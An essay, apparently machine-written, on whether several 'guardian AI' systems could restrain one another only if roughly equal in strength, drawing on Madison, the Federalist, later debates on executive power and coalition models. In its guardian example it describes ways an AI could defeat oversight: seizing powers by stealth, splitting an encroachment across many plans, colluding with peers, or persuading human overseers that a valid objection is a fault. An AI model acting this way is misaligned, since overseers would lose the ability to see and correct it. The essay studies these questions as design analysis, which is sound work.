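# Rough parity of strength as a condition for checks and balances among guardian AIs

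## What are guardian AIs, and what would it mean for them to check one another?

A guardian AI is a very capable AI system with authority to prevent a defined class of catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the release of an AI system that nobody can control. Nobody has built one. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since at least 2001, at first as a single system that watches over everyone. Some writers would instead divide the work among several guardians that restrain one another, as the legislature, executive and courts do under some constitutions.

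In a divided system of this kind, a branch is any separate holder of power, whether a department of government, a guardian AI or a body of people. A check is one branch's power to block, delay, expose or reverse what another does. James Madison, one of the chief drafters of the US Constitution, warned in 1788 that checks fail when one branch is stronger than the rest and draws power to itself. Guardian AIs could easily differ in strength, both from one another and from the people who oversee them.

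### Early proposals for a single guardian

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a "Sysop Scenario" (from "system operator"), in which one superintelligent AI serves as an operating system for the whole Solar System and steps in when someone tries to coerce or abuse another being. He expected one system rather than many because, if each new superintelligence ran its own domain, sooner or later one would turn out to be an aggressor, even if most were benign. It would then overrun everyone an existing superintelligence was not already protecting. If domains instead had perfect defences, nobody could rescue people whose own rulers tortured them.

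In a mailing-list post, *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001), Yudkowsky called the scenario a prediction rather than a plan and left the decision to the first superintelligence. In an earlier exchange, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), he wrote that a Sysop would give up the role if the arrangement broke down. He also treated "No one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim that, if true, would call for several independent civilisations.

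Ten years later the AI researcher Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a more modest and more temporary guardian. His Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to build something better. Its limits would be built into its goals, as strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would also have a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel answered "Oops" to his own question about what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny started work.

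The idea still appears in more recent work on AI policy. In one of the imagined futures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a superhuman AI sets up a global monitoring regime to prevent the development of misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals depart from what people intended.

### Why some would divide the work

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both rely mainly on the guardian's own design to keep it safe. Yudkowsky traced the abuse of power to human evolution and saw no good reason to expect it of minds in general, and Goertzel called "power corrupts" a statement about human psychology. If they are right, and the builders get the goals right, a guardian needs little outside restraint. But getting the goals right is the hard part. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* cites an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that a safe Nanny would require solving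 most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully "Friendly" superintelligence, the task Goertzel hoped to postpone.

A single guardian could also be dangerous before anyone switches it on. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that a nuclear-armed state has a reason to launch a first strike while it still can if it believes a rival's AI is about to take over the world.

The case for having several guardians is that they are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. Suppose that each of three guardians has a one in ten chance of going wrong, that the failures are independent, and that no harmful act can go ahead without the support of at least two guardians. The chance that at least two go wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or just under 3%, compared with 10% for a single guardian. These numbers are invented, and the gain depends on two conditions. The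 failures must be independent, which is doubtful for systems that share training data or methods, and any two guardians must be able to stop the third. If one guardian can act regardless of what the others do, the risk is at least 10%, no lower than with a single guardian.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* makes a similar case for superintelligent systems, arguing that trustworthiness can emerge from the interactions of several imperfectly aligned systems even if no single one deserves trust. The opposing worry is collusion, in which parties who were supposed to check each other cooperate in ways that defeat the purpose of the check. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post responding to the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, describes both views. *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US Constitution. Yudkowsky,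 who by then argued against relying on many co-equal AIs, feared that they would cooperate well enough to function as one. They might respect every check among themselves and still act as an unchecked government toward humanity. Equal strength would not prevent that, so parity could be at most a necessary condition for restraint.

Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems in general would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applies mainly to an AI competing with roughly equal rivals, and the Nanny would have none. Dividing the Nanny's role among several well-matched guardians would give each of them such rivals, so Omohundro's argument could apply to them.

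### A running example

Suppose that governments have set up three guardians and a human council:

- The AI-development guardian watches data centres and research projects for dangerous AI systems.
- The biological guardian watches laboratories and DNA suppliers for the makings of a pandemic.
- The enforcement guardian can act on networks and machines. It can disconnect a building, shut down a computer or lock a piece of laboratory equipment.
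- The human council has formal power over all three. Its members are the human overseers, the people with authority to inspect, overrule or shut down the guardians.

The two watching guardians can investigate and report, but they cannot touch the machines. The enforcement guardian may act only on a report from one of them. It must post its plan an hour before it acts, and during that hour either watching guardian may block the plan and refer it to the council. Only the council may grant a power that outlasts a single operation.

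This arrangement combines two ideas that people often confuse. Separation of powers means that different bodies hold different functions. Here, two guardians find threats, a third acts on them, and the council rules on disputes. Checks and balances means that each branch can resist the others. Without the right to block a plan, the functions would still be separate, but nothing would stop the enforcement guardian from applying a report about one building to a whole city. Checks can also exist without separation, as they would among three identical guardians that could each do everything and veto the other two.

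Designers of today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, already use separation of duties on a small scale. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to accounting. In its version for agents built on large language models (LLMs), one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. Adding agents does not by itself separate their powers. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes authority replication, where a new agent becomes another independent holder of an existing power, from authority separation, where several agents must act together. In its banking example, the agent handling a customer's case has direct access to payments, so it can pay compensation on its own. Likewise, a second enforcement guardian with the same powers as the first would add another danger without restraining the first.

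These designs are vulnerable to collusion among their parts. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) assigns proposing, deciding and authorising to three layers of software, so that no single component can turn a language model's error into an action. The split is useful only if the layers cannot collude to get round the policies. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes the same failure, in which agents that can approve one another's requests are in effect approving their own. *AgentCity* (2026) adds checks to separation, with three isolated branches that each constrain the other two.

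All of this evidence is about design and about agents of modest power. The designs also rely on fixed rules, such as a policy store that the agents cannot write to. It is much less clear whether such rules would hold against a system far more capable than the people who wrote them.

### Authority, strength, capability and speed

A branch's authority is what the rules permit it to do, and its strength is what it can actually do or prevent. In the example, the council has the most authority, since it may overrule or shut down every guardian, but it could easily have the least strength. Someone on the council has to recognise when to order a shutdown, and the order then has to reach the right machines and work.

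Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines this problem for a single superintelligent authority under human oversight. He calls for a technical guarantee of shutdown as well as a legal right to it, and says that exercising the right "must not require capabilities that exceed those of the overriding body." Ordinary delegation works because a legislature can monitor an agency, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost argues that if the cognitive gap is large enough, the relationship may reverse, because the agent understands its overseers far better than they understand it.

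A capability gap is a difference in how well two parties reason, plan, persuade, detect or act, and a speed gap is a difference in how fast they can observe, decide and act. The two often occur together but need different remedies. If the enforcement guardian reasons no better than the council but works ten thousand times faster, a compulsory delay might offset its advantage. Delay achieves little if the council could study a plan for a month and still not understand it.

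A gap in strength is different from a gap in intelligence or speed. The enforcement guardian controls machines and the watching guardians do not, so it could be much stronger than they are even if all three were equally intelligent and quick.

### One check, step by step

Suppose the AI-development guardian reports that a company is secretly training a dangerous system in one data centre. The enforcement guardian posts a plan to disconnect the building. The plan also gives the enforcement guardian permanent control of the exchange that carries the region's internet traffic, so that the company cannot move its work elsewhere. Only the council may grant a lasting power, so this clause is an encroachment, meaning that one branch is taking over a power assigned to another. The AI-development guardian doesn't object, because the plan would stop the training run. The biological guardian does object,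 and its check has four steps.

1. Notice. The biological guardian reads the plan within the hour and picks out the clause about the exchange, which an operation against one building does not need.
2. Understand. It works out what the clause would allow. Whoever controls the exchange can delay or alter the traffic of every laboratory in the region, including the data on which the biological guardian itself depends.
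3. Object. It blocks the plan and sends its reasons to the council in a form that people can test, with a list of the laboratories affected and a narrower plan that would cut off the data centre just as well.
4. Make the objection stick. Equipment at the exchange obeys a command only if it carries two digital signatures, one from the enforcement guardian and one from a watching guardian that has not blocked the plan. The biological guardian's block suspends both watching guardians' signatures until the council rules. The council strikes out the clause, and the enforcement guardian carries out the narrower plan.

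Here the parties are well matched. The biological guardian can read as fast as the enforcement guardian can write, it can recognize what the plan would do, and the equipment gives its refusal some force. A gap in strength between them can break any of the four steps. If the rules allow an exception for emergencies and the enforcement guardian can act in milliseconds, it may take over the exchange before anyone has read the plan. A more capable enforcement guardian could spread the same power over forty plans, with one harmless-looking clause in each, so that the biological guardian reads them all without seeing their combined effect. It might also argue better and persuade the council that a sound objection is a malfunction.

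The last step is the easiest for designers of monitoring to overlook. As *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. In the example, the check depends on the two-signature rule, and that rule lasts only as long as the enforcement guardian, which is built to act on machines, cannot forge a signature or replace the equipment.

Political theory divides accountability in a similar way. Rost takes from the scholar Bovens a division into transparency, answerability and sanction, meaning that overseers can see what an institution does and why, demand that it justify itself, and impose consequences. Understanding is not listed separately, and among people it hardly needs to be, since an official who can read another's reasons can usually follow them. Rost's central claim is that theories of governance have always tacitly relied on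 this rough cognitive parity. When it disappears, he argues, safeguards that normally work independently begin to degrade together, because each depends on the same capacity for oversight. His argument is conceptual and concerns humans overseeing one superintelligence, so it leaves open what happens when the overseers include other guardian AIs.

One reason to divide power among guardian AIs is to give them overseers who can keep up with them. There are no guardian AIs to observe, so evidence on whether this would work has to come from constitutional history, formal models, experiments on current AI systems and recent incidents. The question is whether mutual restraint needs rough parity, a distribution of strength in which no branch can override the checks of the others, and if it does, how rough the parity can be.

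## Why did the American founders fear that one branch would outweigh the others, and were they right?

The American founders faced the problem of unequal branches in their state governments. After 1776 the states wrote constitutions that assigned lawmaking, administration and judging to separate departments. By the late 1780s James Madison had concluded that the legislatures were taking over the powers of the other two. He explained why in *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed federal Constitution.

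Madison, in *The Federalist 48* (1 February 1788), took it as evident that no department should have "an overruling influence" over the others, directly or indirectly. This is close to rough parity, since it forbids domination but allows considerable inequality. Most state constitutions relied on written boundaries to keep the departments separate. Madison called these "parchment barriers" and thought experience had shown them to be much less effective than their drafters believed. He thought the weaker departments needed some practical defence against the more powerful one, which in America was the legislature.

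### Where the legislature's strength came from

Madison thought the branch to fear most depended on the form of government. He wrote that people are right to watch the executive where a hereditary monarch has extensive powers. He also expected trouble from the executive in a direct democracy, because a crowd of citizens who make the laws in person cannot deliberate steadily or act in concert, and ambitious magistrates can exploit that weakness in an emergency. His warning about legislatures applied to a representative republic whose constitution limits both the executive's powers and its time in office. In such a republic, he thought the legislature had four advantages.

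A legislature's powers are broad, and their limits are hard to define. A law that sets general rules for land disputes is plainly legislation, while a law that names the winner of one lawsuit is effectively a court judgment. Many measures fall somewhere in between, and Madison observed that it is often hard to tell whether a measure goes beyond the legislative sphere. Legislatures can therefore hide an encroachment inside complicated and indirect measures. Executive and judicial powers are narrower and simpler, so the overreach would be obvious at once if a governor levied a tax or a judge raised a regiment.

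The legislature also controlled the money. It alone could tax, and it had a strong influence over the pay of officers in the other departments in every state, and complete discretion over it in some. A judge whose salary depends on the assembly has a reason not to oppose it, even if he sees clearly what it is doing.

Members of the assembly also grow more confident in their own strength because they believe that the people support them. Madison wrote of a "supposed influence over the people", so the belief could have this effect even if it was false. The assembly's size adds to the danger, because it has enough members to feel the passions of a crowd but few enough to plan and carry out what those passions suggest.

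None of these advantages involves force. On Madison's account, an assembly with no soldiers could outweigh a governor who commanded the militia, because it could disguise what it was doing and it controlled the pay of the people best placed to object.

### The evidence from Virginia and Pennsylvania

Madison said that he could collect proofs from the records of every state, and he chose two states as examples. For Virginia he relied on Thomas Jefferson, its former governor. The state's constitution declared that the three departments should be separate, but Jefferson wrote in his *Notes on the State of Virginia* that all the powers of government ended up with the legislature. He wasn't reassured that many people shared these powers, because "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one," or that the voters had chosen them.

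Jefferson also described how the checks failed. Governors and judges depended on the assembly for their living, and some for keeping their posts, so they were unlikely to resist. If they did, the assembly could pass its decision as a statute, which bound the other branches. The assembly had often decided questions of rights that belonged in the courts, and its direction of the executive while in session was becoming "habitual and familiar". Jefferson knew the system well, but he also had a stake in the matter, since he had held one of the offices he described as overrun.

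The evidence from Pennsylvania is better because it comes from an official inquiry. The state's constitution required a Council of Censors, which met in 1783 and 1784, to examine whether the legislature and the executive had kept within their powers. Madison reports that the council's two opposing sides agreed on most of the facts. The legislature had passed a great many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, a step the constitution required. It had also violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution expressly fixed, and taken over executive powers and court cases. Madison attributed some of these breaches to the war with Britain and most of them to the design of the government.

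The council found that the executive had often broken the constitution too, and Madison tried to explain this away. He argued that many of the breaches arose from the needs of the war or followed recommendations from Congress or the commander-in-chief, and that most of the others matched the declared or known wishes of the legislature. He added that Pennsylvania's executive was unusual in having many members, so that, as in an assembly, nobody felt individually responsible and each member was emboldened by the others.

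The point about the legislature's wishes helps Madison's case, since an executive that breaks the law to please the legislature is hardly a rival to it. His point about numbers is weaker, because if a misbehaving executive counts as a kind of legislature, very little evidence could count against his theory. Madison was also an advocate who chose his own examples, and they came from a period that was largely wartime. The Pennsylvania record does support his narrower conclusion that written limits were not enough. The state constitution even set up a body to look for violations, and it found many of them after they had happened.

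### The attempt to combine two weak branches

Madison had made a stronger version of this argument the previous summer, at the Philadelphia convention that drafted the federal Constitution. The delegates were considering whether the executive should have a veto over laws. Teaching American History's *The Judiciary* reproduces an earlier debate in which James Wilson of Pennsylvania argued for an absolute veto, saying that without one the legislature could "at any moment sink [the executive] into non-existence".

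On 21 July 1787 Wilson proposed that the national judges share the veto with the executive. He said judges could refuse to apply an unconstitutional law, but a law could be unjust or even destructive without being unconstitutional. Madison seconded the motion. According to *Saturday, July 21*, his notes of the day's debate, he thought it would give the judges another way to defend themselves and give the executive the confidence to use its veto. He thought the only serious objection would be that the motion made the executive or the judges too strong, and he saw no ground for that. He was more afraid that, even with the two departments working together, "the Legislature would still be an overmatch for them."

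A branch is an overmatch, in this sense, if it can beat the other two even when they combine. This is much more serious than being the strongest of the three, because the strongest branch may still lose to the other two together.

Gouverneur Morris supported the motion but doubted that it would be enough. The British king, he said, had such a large stake in his powers, and such good means of defending them, that he would never give any up. The American executive would serve for six years, the term then under discussion, and could be impeached while in office. Morris thought its interest in its powers would be slight and temporary and its defences weak, and he feared that the judges' support would not make up the difference. He also rejected the complaint that a shared veto mixed the departments together. If three neighbours have separate farms, he said, giving each a right to defend his land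 does not blend the farms into one.

The opponents had several different worries:

- Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts doubted that judges needed the help. English judges had no such power, he said, and nobody invaded their jurisdiction. (Morris replied that English judges in fact had a large share in making laws.) Gorham also feared for the executive, since the judges would outnumber it in any joint council and could use the veto to "sacrifice him".
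- Elbridge Gerry, also of Massachusetts, thought the executive knew its own rights best and should defend them alone. He would rather have given it an absolute veto than bind it to the judges in an "alliance against the Legislature".
- Caleb Strong, from the same state, argued that judges who had taken part in making a law might not interpret it impartially.
- Luther Martin of Maryland called the plan a dangerous innovation. The judges would already be able to reject unconstitutional laws, so a share in the veto would give them a "double negative". They would also lose the people's confidence if they had to argue against popular measures.

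Wilson answered Gerry that the executive and the judges had to combine their weight to balance the legislature's. He told Gorham that a suitable voting rule could protect the executive from the judges.

The motion failed by four states to three. The National Park Service's *July 21, 1787* lists Connecticut, Maryland and Virginia in favour, and Massachusetts, Delaware and the two Carolinas against. The Pennsylvania and Georgia delegations were each divided, and New Jersey was absent. The delegates then agreed without opposition to give the executive alone a veto that two-thirds of each house could override.

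The joint veto never came into force, so nobody found out whether Congress would have been too strong for it. But Gerry and Gorham had identified a real difficulty. An alliance strong enough to hold back the strongest branch may go on to dominate it, and one partner may dominate the other. Supporters of the motion could not show that it would add just enough power, because nobody in the debate could measure power.

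The Constitutionalist's *July 21* reports that Wilson and Madison tried once more on 15 August and failed again. The defeat may have left the judges with more power over constitutional questions than the motion would have given them. Congress could have overridden a joint veto, but no ordinary vote in Congress can reverse a court's ruling that a law is unconstitutional. Madison later told James Monroe that a veto of this kind, restricted to constitutional points, would have settled whether judges could annul laws.

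### Defence in proportion to danger

In *Federalist, no. 51* (6 February 1788), Madison turned to remedies. He argued that each department should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others and should not depend on them for their pay. He allowed an exception for judges, who need special qualifications. Another department might choose them, because permanent tenure would soon end any sense of obligation to whoever chose them.

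Madison argued that, besides independence, the people who run each department need "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment. Morris had made a similar distinction between the king's interest in his powers and his ability to defend them. Madison wanted to supply the motive by tying an official's private interest to the rights of his office, so that one who wanted power for himself would defend the office's powers.

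Madison wrote that each department's defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". He ruled out equality because the legislature necessarily predominates in a republic, which makes it "not possible to give to each department an equal power of self defence". By this standard, a department that faces the legislature needs a much stronger defence than one that faces a weak rival. To apply it, a designer has to know who is likely to attack whom, and how powerfully.

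Madison proposed to begin by dividing the strong branch, the legislature, into two chambers with different methods of election and different principles of action. The chambers would be as little connected as their common work and dependence on society allowed. An encroachment would then need the support of two bodies that did not think alike.

He also wanted to strengthen the weak branch, the executive. Its natural defense was an absolute veto, but he thought this might be neither entirely safe nor sufficient by itself. An executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might use it treacherously on extraordinary ones.

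Madison suggested that some "qualified connection" between the weak executive and the weaker chamber of the legislature might lead that chamber to defend the executive's rights without deserting its own branch. He left the connection vague in the essay, but the two-thirds rule for vetoes shows how such support could protect a president who could never defeat the whole legislature. If all thirteen original states had two senators present, overriding a veto would take 18 of the 26. A president could therefore block a bill with the support of nine senators, about a third of the chamber, even if every member of the House wanted it.

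Madison also expected the states and the federal government to control each other, which, together with the checks among the three branches, provided what he called a "double security".

### Did the executive become the stronger branch?

Some delegates already worried more about the other branches than about the legislature. George Mason of Virginia had supported the joint veto, but later the same day he called the executive's appointment of judges "a dangerous prerogative" that might give the executive influence over the judiciary. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut thought the executive would be more open to intrigue than the Senate. Morris replied that anyone willing to trust the executive with command of the army had no reasonable ground to distrust it with the appointment of judges. Mason and Gerry later refused to sign the finished Constitution, and Martin campaigned against it. All three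 were Anti-Federalists, as opponents of ratification were called, and some Anti-Federalists feared the president or the federal courts more than Congress.

Many modern scholars side with those who feared the president. Huq (2012) wrote in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* that the executive's dominance of the American republic is close to "a tenet of faith" among constitutional scholars. His article reviews *The Executive Unbound* (2010), in which the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that the major constraints on the president come from neither the law nor the other branches.

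Their argument, as Huq summarises it, is that Congress and the courts lack the ability or the incentive to gather and process the information they need to act quickly or supervise the executive well. Judges are also reluctant to intervene because they have less democratic legitimacy. Congress therefore fails to anticipate a crisis and then grants broad new powers once one arrives, while the courts lag far behind. They also argue that the executive can divide its rivals and deal with them separately, and that statutes intended to restrain it contain so many exceptions and elastic standards that they have little effect.

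Posner and Vermeule had argued in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that Congress delegated large new powers to the executive after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again in the financial crisis of 2008. They thought broad political processes explained this better than legal or constitutional constraints did, and they expected the trend to continue. Harvard Law School's *New book by Vermeule and Posner* quotes Vermeule's picture of the Constitution in 2020, with Congress and the courts as "marginal actors, who carp from the sidelines". A review in Law & Liberty quotes the book's claim that "the legally constrained executive is now a historical curiosity."

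Madison did not include information or speed among the legislature's advantages, but the argument closely resembles what he said about direct democracies. He thought a body that cannot deliberate steadily or act together is vulnerable to its own magistrates in an emergency. If Congress in a financial panic behaves more like that body than like the purposeful state assemblies he described, his reasoning implies that the executive is the danger. He also assumed that the constitution carefully limited the executive's powers, and that assumption becomes less accurate each time Congress delegates more power to the executive.

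Posner and Vermeule think that public opinion restrains presidents. Voters cannot easily tell whether a president means well, so a president who wants their trust has to do things that an ill-intentioned one would be unwilling to do, such as disclosing information or sharing power with opponents. They regard an executive that dominates within these limits as both inevitable and desirable.

Huq's reply begins with an event that should fit Posner and Vermeule's theory. On 25 September 2008, less than two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson needed money from Congress to stop a financial collapse. Few legislators understood the highly technical subject, and time was short. When a White House meeting with congressional leaders broke up in disarray, Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and pleaded with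 her to act. Congress eventually passed the legislation, and Posner and Vermeule count the episode as one driven by events and executive proposals. Huq thinks their account fails to explain why Paulson had to ask Congress at all.

Much of Huq's answer concerns Congress's control of money. An 1849 law requires the executive to pay what it receives into the Treasury, so it cannot build up its own income. The Anti-Deficiency Act, first passed in 1870, forbids agencies to commit more money than Congress has appropriated and sets civil and criminal penalties for violations. In the early 1970s, President Nixon refused to spend large amounts of money that Congress had appropriated. Congress restricted the practice by law in 1974, and the Supreme Court also upheld limits on it. Huq concedes that the 1974 law had mixed results, since Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, withheld more money by interpreting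 the law creatively.

Madison listed control of public money among the legislature's advantages in 1788, and Huq's evidence suggests that it still restrained presidents more than two centuries later. Huq adds that presidents often fail to get what they want from Congress. Even during the Depression, Congress rejected many of Franklin Roosevelt's proposals to reorganise the government. George W. Bush's legislative agenda was half the size of Nixon's in his first term. Presidents may have sought fewer laws because they had found ways to act without them, but Huq points out that they can do this only where Congress has left them the power.

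The two sides partly agree. Posner and Vermeule accept that Congress places some checks on presidents, and Huq accepts that the law often fails to restrain them. He sees some merit in the idea that Congress can block a new initiative more easily than it can control the use of powers the president already has. But he cites research showing that Congress has influenced military operations through hearings and proposed legislation. He also acknowledges that scholars have no agreed baseline for deciding which branch has won a particular struggle. He thinks law and politics restrain presidents together, and he worried that changes in national politics were weakening this joint restraint.

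Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, accepts that power has tilted toward the executive, an observation he calls trite, but denies that restraint has disappeared. Drawing on Jack Goldsmith's case studies of presidential power after 2001, he argues that legal rules regularly lead presidents to act against their own policy priorities and those of their supporters. The rules work, in his view, because American culture deeply respects legality. He warns that scholars who describe executive dominance as inevitable may help to entrench it. If he is right, some of the restraint on a strong branch comes from shared respect for the rules and can last only as long as people in power keep that respect.

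Commentators also disagree about which branch benefits from vague law. Posner and Vermeule think that loose standards in administrative law free the executive. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books argues that they mainly help the courts, because judges can decide how closely to examine an agency's actions.

The evidence in these works suggests that the president may have been the strongest branch but was not an overmatch in Madison's sense. Congress and the Supreme Court both opposed Nixon's refusal to spend, and he lost. If Posner and Vermeule are right, such joint opposition is rare because the executive can keep its rivals apart. Huq and Mortenson wrote in 2012 and 2014, so their evidence cannot settle how the branches compare today.

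### Parties that unite the branches

Madison also assumed that officials would defend the branch they served. Posner and Vermeule think this was his central mistake. *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, a law review article on competing theories of the subject, reports their view that the separation of powers collapsed because personal ambition did not lead officials to support their own institutions.

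In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that the founders failed to foresee how political parties would overwhelm the constitutional structure. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, legislators have little reason to restrain a president whose success is also theirs. *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, The Law School Magazine's summary of the paper, reported that one party had controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

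Levinson and Pildes argue that the courts do not supply the missing check when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Judges usually uphold presidential action that Congress has authorised or at least silently accepted, so they have little room to object when the two branches agree. Levinson and Pildes conclude that strongly independent judicial review may be possible "only when least necessary". One of their proposed reforms would give the minority party in Congress oversight tools, such as the power to issue subpoenas, because its members still have a motive to use them.

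The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) distinguishes checks between parties from checks between branches. When members of Congress resist a president of the other party, the parties are checking each other. Under Madison's theory, members should protect Congress's powers no matter who is president, and the post treats their failure to do so as a breakdown of the separation of powers.

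New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* supports Levinson and Pildes with a list of occasions when Congress seriously challenged the executive. In Watergate, the 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, Democrats in Congress investigated Republican administrations. Republican Congresses impeached Democratic presidents Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton. Donald Trump's two impeachments, in 2019 and 2021, fit the pattern too, since Democrats controlled the House both times.

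But a list of famous confrontations tends to miss quieter checks, and in some of Huq's examples Congress checked a president of its own party. Roosevelt was a Democrat, and so were most members of the Congress that rejected so many of his proposals. When Barack Obama tried to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay, Democrats controlled both chambers of the Congress that blocked the transfer of detainees by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised Levinson and Pildes's paper but thought it might overstate its thesis in places. He gave the example of Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried to protect congressional power under a Republican president, though without notable success. Party loyalty seems to weaken Congress's motive to resist the president without removing it.

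Madison's theory of faction may explain the omission. He argued in Federalist 51 that a large republic would contain so many interests that a majority would seldom unite for unjust purposes. This theory left little room for a durable national party that could capture both elected branches. Equal strength would not solve that problem, since two equally strong branches under one party may be able to resist each other but not want to.

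Divided government can partly offset a gap in strength between branches. Elinson observes in *The Merits of Faction* that scholars have long worried about the president's growing capacity leaving Congress behind, but also that the opposing party controls Congress increasingly often. A gap in capacity may matter less when the weaker branch has a strong motive to resist.

### How the balance moved after 1788

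Madison was probably right about the state governments he knew, and right that written limits would not enforce themselves. But he expected republican government itself to make the legislature predominant, and the balance between the branches turned out to change over time. *Separation of Powers Metatheory* says of the federal government as a whole, "The branches today are not the branches of 1789." Reforms, conflicts between the branches, and military and economic shocks have altered them, even where the constitutional text stayed the same.

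Huq cites the political scientist Stephen Skowronek, who found that the institutions around the presidency had grown stronger along with it. Thomas Jefferson faced a poorly organised Congress and had more freedom of action in the early 1800s than Ronald Reagan had in the 1980s. Josh Chafetz, whose book *Congress's Constitution* (2017) is the subject of *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, sees nothing in Congress's constitutional position that forces it to be the weaker branch. He thinks the written rules settle relatively little, and that each branch gains or loses authority as it argues its case before the public. A branch that falls behind can therefore recover if it has the time and will to reorganise.

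Madison mainly described a strong legislature taking powers from its rivals, but in the crises that Posner and Vermeule studied, the legislature gave power away by passing laws. A rule against encroachment does not protect against this, because the branch that loses power has agreed to the loss.

Some of the founders' safeguards against a strong legislature can make it harder for Congress to recover power it has lost to the president. With every seat filled and every member voting, 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators can grant the president a new power if the president signs the bill. If the president vetoes a later bill to take the power back, Congress needs 290 representatives and 67 senators to override the veto. The convention created the veto so that a weak executive could defend itself, but it works equally well for a strong executive. Requiring two chambers to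 agree makes an oppressive law less likely to pass, but it also slows Congress's response when the executive acts first.

Commensurate defence remains a reasonable standard under these conditions, but a designer has to reapply it as the branches change in strength. A branch that was weak when the rules were written may later become the danger, and the old defences may then help it. In the example of the three guardian AIs, the council's sole right to grant lasting powers guards against a guardian that seizes them. That right would not help if the council itself gave the powers away in one emergency after another, and later found that it could not manage without the guardian that held them.

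## How equal do the branches need to be?

Madison thought it impossible to give every branch an equal power of self-defence, but he never said how much inequality a system of checks could stand. "Rough parity" might mean any of four things:

1. Equal strength: each branch can do and prevent as much as any other.
2. No overmatch: no branch is stronger than all the others combined.
3. Costly encroachment: each branch can resist well enough that an attacker would lose more than it gained by taking over its powers.
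4. Power to block: each branch can stop certain actions by the others, even if it can do little on its own.

Equal strength rules out an overmatch, but it isn't necessary. If three guardians have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest still loses to the other two together. Ruling out an overmatch is therefore a weaker requirement than equality, but it also gives weaker protection, because a branch under attack is safe only if the others come to its aid.

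Blocking usually takes much less general strength than acting. A bank clerk who holds one of the two keys needed to open a vault can keep a far more powerful colleague out, as long as the colleague cannot take the key or force the door. The power to block is the closest of the four standards to the basic idea of rough parity, which is that no branch can override another's checks.

Whether encroachment can be deterred depends on the value of what could be taken as well as on the strength of the parties. Suppose the enforcement guardian values permanent control of the region's internet exchange at 100, in invented units. If the biological guardian can defeat only three attempts in ten, an attempt brings an expected gain of 0.7 × 100 = 70. To deter it, the penalty for a failed attempt would have to be more than 233, since 0.3 × 233 is about 70. If the biological guardian can defeat nine attempts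 in ten, a penalty of just over 11 is enough. If the exchange were worth ten times as much, the penalty would have to be ten times as large. Equal strength could therefore fail to deter encroachment if one guardian held something valuable enough, and a weak guardian could be safe if it had nothing worth taking.

Madison's text most strongly supports the standard that each branch be able to impose losses on any branch that encroaches on it, because he wanted each department's defence to match the danger of attack. He also feared that one department could overpower another, which suggests that he saw preventing this as a minimum requirement. He was more cautious about giving a branch the power to block another, since he had doubts about an absolute veto.

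### Which groups hold together?

Economists have studied the same problem in governments where no court or constitution can hold the rulers to their agreements. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), a working paper that became *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin asked which members of a ruling group can expect to stay in it.

Each member of the group has a fixed strength. Someone proposes a smaller ruling group, and if members with more than half of the total strength support the proposal, everyone outside the smaller group permanently loses power. The survivors can then do the same to one another. Each member wants most to be in the group that finally rules, and then to hold as large a share of that group's strength as possible. So before joining a plot, a member has to consider whether the other plotters will turn on it next.

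The formal condition has two parts. Write γᵢ for the strength of member i. A smaller group Y can take over from a larger group X if

sum of γᵢ over Y > α × (sum of γᵢ over X),

where α is the share of strength needed, one half in the simplest case. A group is stable if no smaller group inside it can both take over and be stable itself. The definition refers to itself, but it isn't circular, because a single ruler has no smaller group inside and is always stable. From there one can work upwards to pairs, trios and larger groups. If the original group is unstable, the winner is the weakest group that can take over and hold together, since its members get the largest shares. The model leaves out exact ties.

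With α at one half, no pair is stable, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's strength and can remove the weaker. This makes three guardians with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 stable. Their total strength is 12, so none of them can win alone. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker has reason not to join. For example, if the 4 joined the 5 against the 3, the 4 would be removed next.

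If the branch with strength 5 had strength 10 instead, it would hold more than half of the total of 17 and rule alone. The other two would have every reason to unite against it, but their combined strength would be only 7, too little to stop it.

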